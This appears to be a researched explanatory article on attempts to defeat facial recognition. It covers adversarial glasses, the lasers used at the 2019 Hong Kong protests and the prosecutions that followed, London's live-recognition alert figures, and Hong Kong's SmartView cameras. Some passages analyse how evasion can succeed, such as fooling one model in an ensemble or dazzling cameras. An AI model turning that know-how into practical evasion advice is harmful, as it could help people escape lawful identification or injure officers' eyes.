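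Two separate programs for detecting attacked pictures scored 0.52 and 0.71 on the same kind of scale. The better one looks for inputs whose statistics differ from those of the training pictures, and strong colour alters those statistics greatly. A subtler attack might be harder for it to detect.

All these figures are for anti-spoofing. The best evidence on recognition itself comes from plain face masks, which the top algorithms in NIST's tests handled much better after the pandemic began. A plain mask hides the same area every time and isn't tailored to the model, so that progress may not carry over to computed patterns.

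### Agreement between models and frames

Finally, an operator can run several recognition models and require all of them to match, which makes impersonation harder. In the digital tests of the face-like glasses, impersonation succeeded least often on FaceNet, in 46.3% of cases. A gate that required a match from ArcFace, CosFace and FaceNet would therefore have let in at most that share of attempts.

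Requiring all the models to agree on a match also helps people who want to avoid recognition, because they only have to defeat one model. A street camera system would work better if it raised an alert when any model found a match. In the dodging tests, the glasses defeated CosFace in 61% of cases, so they would have defeated all three models in at most 61%.

If each of three models misses 2% of genuine users, requiring all three to match could miss up to 6%. Accepting a match from any of them could produce up to three times as many false alerts as a single model. Requiring a match in several frames, like requiring all three models to match, makes impersonation harder but evasion easier.

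Attackers already compute patterns against several models at once, so combining three similar networks may add little protection. Models that differ in design and training data should be harder to fool together, if none is much weaker than the rest. An easily fooled model adds false alerts but few extra recognitions when a match from any one model is enough, and when all the models must agree, a person can avoid recognition by fooling only that one.

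## Protest use of lasers, and what disruption changes in systems in use

Laser pointers became known as a defence against facial recognition during the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, which began over a bill to allow extradition to mainland China. Protesters aimed them at cameras, but the press reports and official statements from the time don't show that a laser stopped any system from recognising anyone.

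### How the claim spread

On 21 July 2019, protesters in Hong Kong sprayed paint on security cameras outside the Chinese government's liaison office and aimed lasers at them. Business Insider, citing the New York Times, described these as facial recognition cameras. Ten days later, the freelance journalist Alessandra Bocchi posted a video of laser beams crossing a line of riot police, and wrote that protesters were using the lasers to avoid facial recognition. HuffPost UK's *Why Lasers Have Become The Weapon Of Choice Among Hong Kong Protesters* attributed this explanation to her, while The Independent's *Hong Kong protesters use lasers to avoid facial recognition cameras* presented it as fact.

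The video shows beams bouncing off police shields and helmets, but not what a camera recorded or whether software was searching its pictures for faces. DIYPhotography quotes Victor Gevers of the non-profit GDI Foundation, who told CBC News that the authorities used several kinds of facial recognition and that a laser causes lens flare when it hits a camera. The claim about flare is consistent with optics, but the claim about the authorities is harder to confirm.

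Another popular video seemed to show protesters wearing small projectors that cast a different face over their own. Snopes traced it to an art project by students in Utrecht, one of whom had uploaded the footage in 2017.

### Whether recognition was running

In June 2019, the Hong Kong government told lawmakers in a written reply, *LCQ15*, that no department had bought or developed CCTV with automated facial recognition, or applied the technology to existing CCTV.

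However, a Bloomberg report from that October, carried by The Japan Times (2019), cited unnamed people familiar with the matter who said police had had access to face-matching software from iOmniscient, an Australian company, for at least three years. They also said the company's engineers had trained dozens of officers. The sources did not know whether police were using the software on the protests. Both accounts could be true if police had the software but had not applied it to CCTV.

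The same report describes cameras outside some government buildings that could recognise faces but had the function turned off. The department that ran them had sent footage to police seven times since the protests began, so a camera could help police identify someone even with facial recognition off.

*Hong Kong's Mask Ban Pits Anonymity Against the Surveillance State* (Elegant and McGregor, 2019) reports that Hong Kong police had refused requests for information on their use of facial recognition. In November, the Hong Kong government's *LCQ11* acknowledged that police used software to help identify suspects but withheld the details, saying disclosure could weaken their ability to fight crime. The government gave much the same answer in March 2020. Stuart Hargreaves, a law professor who studies surveillance, told Bloomberg that "we simply do not know".

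The lasers may still have helped protesters even if no facial recognition software was in use, because an officer can't recognise a face in a part of a recording that a beam has spoiled. But there is no published count of the recordings that lasers spoiled or the people they protected.

Masks were far more common than lasers, and they hide the face from every camera without being aimed. In October 2019, the government used an emergency law to ban masks and face paint at protests. How well face paint thwarts facial recognition depends heavily on the pattern and the recognition model, so Elegant and McGregor's statement that it has been shown to work is too broad.

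### When a laser pointer counts as a weapon

On 6 August 2019, police arrested Keith Fong, president of the student union at Hong Kong Baptist University, after off-duty officers saw him buy ten laser pointers from a street stall for HK$4,200 (about US$540). The union said he wanted them for stargazing. The Hong Kong government's *Laser guns can cause injury* (2019) gives the police view that such devices were offensive weapons because they could injure people.

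At a press conference the next day, officers used one of Fong's pointers to burn paper. South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong police defend arrest of Baptist University student leader* puts the distance at no more than arm's length. When reporters asked about longer distances, Senior Superintendent Steve Li said the damage would be less, but that he was not an expert, according to Hong Kong Free Press.

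In the earlier 5 mW example, the light at the centre of the beam is about 90 times weaker at 15 m than at half a metre. Protesters demonstrated the effect of distance by shining dozens of lasers at a newspaper, which did not burn. However, paper is a poor guide to the danger for eyes, because the eye focuses the beam onto a much smaller spot.

Fong's case did not reach a verdict until February 2022. Judge Douglas Yau rejected the stargazing explanation. He thought Fong had most probably bought the pointers for himself and others to use at protests, and had been reckless about whether they would injure anyone. Wong reports in *Hong Kong protests* that Yau nevertheless acquitted Fong of possessing offensive weapons, because there was no protest in the neighbourhood at the time and investigators had found no suitable battery at Fong's home.

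Fong still went to prison for nine months. According to Hong Kong Free Press (2022), the sentence was for resisting a police officer and for resetting his phone before police could seize it as evidence.

In November 2019, a 16-year-old boy became the first person a Hong Kong court had convicted of possessing a laser pointer as an offensive weapon. Police had searched him near a railway station that September and found the laser pointer, a helmet, protective gear and a hiking pole hidden inside a modified umbrella. According to Hong Kong Free Press (2019), the magistrate reasoned that a laser pointer was not an offensive weapon by definition but could injure eyes and skin, and that the boy's location and the other objects he carried showed that he meant to use it against police or others.

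James To, an opposition lawmaker, objected that it was dangerous to infer an intention to attack from protective gear. The boy lost his appeal in May 2020, though, according to *Hong Kong, China*, a chronology on a laser-safety website. He was sentenced to a period in a rehabilitation centre.

Other cases also depended on intent. A magistrate acquitted Lau Kit-yee, a kindergarten teacher who had taken laser pointers to a protest, after she produced old Instagram posts about stargazing. Wong reports that the magistrate could not refute her claim to be a keen stargazer. Hong Kong Free Press (2023) reports that another defendant, sentenced four years after being arrested, received five months for possessing two laser pointers.

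People who shone lights at police as part of a crowd also risked conviction for unlawful assembly. RTHK's *Govt wins fight to jail teen who shone torch at police* (2023) describes the case of Mak Wing-wa, who shone a torch at officers at a gathering of about 100 people. A High Court judge quashed his conviction because he might have been acting independently of three people beside him, who had also shone the torch or a laser pointer. Hong Kong's top court disagreed and ruled for the government.

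### Injuries to eyes and cameras

On 7 August 2019, police said that three officers had received medical treatment after protesters shone lasers at them, and that some still needed hospital follow-up. At Fong's trial, prosecutors said lasers had injured six officers by the time of his arrest. The second number may be higher because it includes injured officers who did not need treatment.

The Hong Kong government's *LCQ22* gives a much larger total of 483 officers injured during operations between 9 June and 29 November. It lists petrol bombs, bricks and knives among the causes, but not lasers. Lasers may still have injured some of these officers, because the list is incomplete and police kept no breakdown. None of these statements gives a diagnosis, so it is unclear whether any officer lost vision permanently.

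Handheld lasers can permanently injure the eye. *Retinal injuries in seven teenage boys from the same handheld laser* explains that the eye focuses laser light onto the central retina, so damage usually affects central vision. It also cites a 2017 review that found published reports of 111 patients with retinal injuries from handheld lasers. A strong laser may look like a weak pointer. Even a brief flash too weak to cause injury can momentarily blind someone, which is dangerous in a crowd or on a road.

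Lasers also damaged the cameras of people who were not the target. PetaPixel's *Hong Kong Protester Lasers Are Frying Photographers’ Cameras* reports that direct hits damaged a video camera's sensor while its owner was filming from behind police lines. Michael Yon, a war correspondent, thought a laser had slightly damaged his phone but wasn't sure. He said most such damage was accidental, although a few people had deliberately aimed at his camera when they thought he was filming something sensitive.

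Police also said that lasers had damaged the sensors in some of their video cameras, but they didn't say how many. Officers still recorded 5,347 camcorder clips at public order events in 2019 and kept 3,804 of them for investigations or as evidence, according to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ20*.

### Later uses of lasers

The man arrested in Clearwater in 2021 damaged the Church of Scientology's cameras, but they recorded him doing it. A person who walks up to a camera and aims a laser at it may appear in many clear frames before the beam reaches the lens.

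In 2026, people in the United States were sharing advice on using green lasers against Flock's number-plate cameras. SlashGear's *Can Green Lasers Damage Flock Cameras?* says that a 5 mW pointer can overload the sensor at close range, for example under 10 m, and that a laser of 500 mW or more could destroy components from up to 100 m away. It cites no test of a Flock camera for either figure. The optics described earlier imply that a 5 mW pointer is powerful enough to dazzle a camera well beyond 10 m, so aim is more likely to be the practical limit.

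SlashGear also makes the doubtful claim that ordinary consumers can't get lasers strong enough to cause permanent damage. US rules limit what sellers may offer as a pointer, but *Holiday Souvenir Gone Wrong*, a medical case report, notes that uncertified green pointers sold online or informally may greatly exceed the limits considered safe.

A plate reader is also a different target from a face-recognition camera because it photographs passing vehicles. A driver who wanted to hide a plate would have to keep a narrow beam on the lens while moving. Someone at the roadside could hold the beam more steadily, but would have to stand near a camera that may have recorded them arriving.

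### Attacks on products in use

None of these laser cases involved a pattern computed to fool a recognition model. The public evidence that such patterns can defeat a product in use seems to come mainly from researchers, who choose the wearer, the lighting and the number of attempts. The AT3D mesh that unlocked a phone is one example, but it does not show that anyone has used such an attack to commit a crime.

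Fraud with photographs, masks and deepfakes is a separate problem. A photograph or realistic mask shows the camera somebody else's face. An attacker may be able to feed a deepfake, a computer-generated imitation of a person, into the software without using the camera. Success with any of these is little evidence of whether printed glasses or make-up work, because those have to change how a model processes the wearer's own face.

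It would also be hard to know whether a computed pattern had worked on the street, because someone who passes a police camera unrecognised triggers no alert and has good reason not to tell anyone.

### What a failed match does

The effect of a successful attack depends on what the system does next.

| System | If the person matches nobody | If the person matches someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Live police watchlist | They pass without an alert | Police may stop them, because the other person is on the list |
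| Search of recorded footage | An investigator can try another frame or camera | The search produces a false lead |
| Entry or border gate | The gate stays shut, or staff check them | They may get in as the other person |
| Phone | It asks for the passcode | It unlocks only if the match is with the owner |

A failed match therefore helps an evader at a watchlist camera but not at a gate, and impersonation has nearly the opposite effect.

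### Live police watchlists

London's Metropolitan Police publishes more detail than most forces about live facial recognition. Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) describes a watchlist of about 17,000 people, compiled mostly from custody photographs. When the software finds a possible match, it alerts an officer in a control van. Nearby officers may then approach the person, ask questions and decide what to do.

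A correct match doesn't always lead to an arrest. During a visit by Reuters, police stopped a man after an alert, questioned him briefly and let him go. They later said the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions rather than an arrest warrant.

The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) shows that alerts are rare. Over four deployments on 6 and 8 January, at a match threshold of 0.64, the system scanned about 61,000 faces and produced 33 alerts. Police classed all 33 as true, though one remained unconfirmed. The alerts led to 15 arrests and four other outcomes, and police took no action on the remaining 14.

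Figures from three other forces show roughly how much the alert rate varies. Those for Greater Manchester Police come from its *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments*, those for Sussex from Biometric Update, and those for the British Transport Police from Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

| Deployment | Faces | Alerts | False alerts | Alerts per 10,000 faces |
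|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, four deployments, January 2026 | 60,990 | 33 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Greater Manchester, city centre, 29 December 2025 | 34,400 | 11 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Sussex, across the county | 180,000 | 61 | 0 | 3.4 |
| British Transport Police, London stations | over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.03 |

The forces use different watchlists and choose different places, so the rates don't show which system is most accurate. The zero correct alerts at London stations could mean that nobody on the list walked past, or that the software missed everyone who did.

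Officers review a match only after the software issues an alert. They can reject a false match, but no alert prompts them to check a person the software failed to match. Officers near the camera might still notice a green beam or a painted face.

A person with a laser pointer has to find a camera's lens before aiming at it, and cameras are becoming harder to locate. In a pilot that began in October 2025, London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) attached 15 cameras to street furniture in Croydon and monitored them remotely instead of from a marked van. Computer Weekly's *Met claims success for permanent facial recognition in Croydon* calls this the force's first covert deployment. The Met says it activates the cameras only when officers are present. Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* reports that the force planned to add fixed cameras in the West End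 and Soho by the end of 2026.

In May 2026, the Metropolitan Police used live facial recognition around an anti-immigration march in central London, which Reuters describes as its first use at a protest. The cameras covered approaches to the march but not the route, so anyone who put on a mask only when the march began might already have passed a camera.

### What the error rates leave out

The Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and recorded ten false alerts, a rate that the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* gives as 0.0003%. Eight of the ten involved people from black ethnic backgrounds, but the Met considers the sample too small for this imbalance to be statistically significant. The Met later reported 12 false alerts for "last year", apparently the calendar year 2025.

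These figures measure how often the system wrongly picks out a passer-by, not how often it misses someone on the list. Almost no passers-by are on the list, so the false-alert rate would stay very low even if the software missed half of the people police were looking for.

Suppose that 40 people on a watchlist walk past a camera in a week. If the software recognises 89% of them, as in the National Physical Laboratory's trial of another police system, it produces about 36 correct alerts. If ten of the 40 wear something that always defeats it, the number falls to about 27. The false-alert rate doesn't change. Police would see fewer alerts, but they couldn't easily tell whether people had evaded the system or fewer people on the watchlist had walked past.

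The arrest figures have a similar limit. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* credits the technology with 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025, so the system finds many wanted people under ordinary conditions. Most of those arrested were probably not using a countermeasure, so the figure is weak evidence of how well it identifies people who are.

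Supporters of facial recognition could reasonably reply that the missing measurements don't show it is easy to defeat either. A system that rarely misses bare faces may also work well on crudely disguised ones, as the best algorithms did on faces with plain masks in NIST's tests. Police could test this by asking some volunteers in an accuracy trial to wear masks, glasses or make-up and comparing their hit rates with everyone else's.

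When journalists asked in November 2026 whether the Hong Kong police's new facial recognition system could identify people in masks or disguises, the police commissioner would not discuss its limits even in general terms, in case criminals used the information. The Standard's *Police to activate facial recognition on SmartView security cameras next week* (2026) reports that he said police could catch offenders whatever disguise they used. That may be true of police work as a whole, but it is not evidence of the software's hit rate.

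Human review also has weaknesses. The Met says that no false alert has ever led to an arrest, but one can still lead to a police stop. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife campaigner, and Big Brother Watch challenged the Met in court after the force's system wrongly identified Thompson as a suspect, but the High Court rejected the challenge in April 2026. Computer Weekly cites research suggesting that live recognition changes whom officers regard as suspicious, which could make their check less independent of the software.

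### Searches of recorded footage

Even if a person avoids a live alert, an investigator can still run a face search on the clearest frame of the recording, or trace the person back through earlier footage to before they put on a mask. A recording dazzled by a laser can also be a clue, because the bright spot is centred on the laser and shows where its holder was standing.

Hong Kong police turned on facial recognition in SmartView, their camera network, on 16 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network*. By then they had installed about 5,000 cameras and connected about 6,000 more from other public bodies. They plan to have 60,000 by 2028.

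SmartView can send live alerts or search old footage. Biometric Update's *Hong Kong to activate AI facial recognition across expanding SmartView network* reports that an officer of at least inspector rank must approve each search. Police may keep the footage for up to 31 days and records of recognised faces, with times and places, for up to 180 days. The Standard's *Police to add AI facial recognition to Smart View CCTV system* says the system won't analyse every camera at once because it lacks the computing power. Someone who sees a SmartView camera therefore can't tell whether it is checking faces now or whether police will search its footage later.

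### Gates and phones

Usually, a person at a facial recognition gate cooperates, and the system compares their face with a single record. At Hong Kong's airport, 68 security gates check that the person entering the restricted area matches the identity on the boarding pass. The government's *LCQ11* reports that the gates were used 17.3 million times between August 2018 and November 2019, or about 40,000 times a day. Passengers who opted out of facial recognition made up about 30,000 of these uses (0.17%), so the airport must have had another way to check them.

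The government gives no error rate for the gates. If they turned away, say, 1% of genuine passengers, staff would handle about 400 people a day. One person whose make-up caused a failed match would not stand out among them, but would still have to show a document to a member of staff.

A phone's owner may want its face recognition to fail. The New York Times' *In Hong Kong Protests, Faces Become Weapons* (2019) describes police grabbing Colin Cheung's jaw and forcing his eyes open to unlock his iPhone with his face. This failed because, as soon as they seized him, he had pressed buttons that disabled face unlocking. His method required no laser, mask or make-up, and it did not depend on how well the phone recognised faces.

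### Why one missed camera may not protect an identity

A person crossing a city passes many cameras. If each one had an independent 10% chance of recording a usable picture of the person's face, the chance of at least one usable picture would be 41% with five cameras and 88% with 20. The chances are not independent in practice, since a good mask may defeat all 20 cameras. A laser pointer, however, protects its holder only from the camera it is hitting.

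Photographers and passers-by also filmed the Hong Kong protests from many angles, and anyone could later search that footage. Privacy International's *Facial recognition increases risk for Hong Kong street protesters* notes that police could identify and arrest people later, even if the crowd had been too large for them to do so at the time.

Police can also follow a person without recognising their face. Distinctive shoes or a bag may link a masked person in one recording to the same person unmasked in another. Software can also compare how people walk, though poor video makes this harder. A number plate or travel card may link a journey to a name. Privacy International's *Hong Kong protesters and police engage in digital arms race* reports that police tracked protest leaders online and tried to get into their phones.
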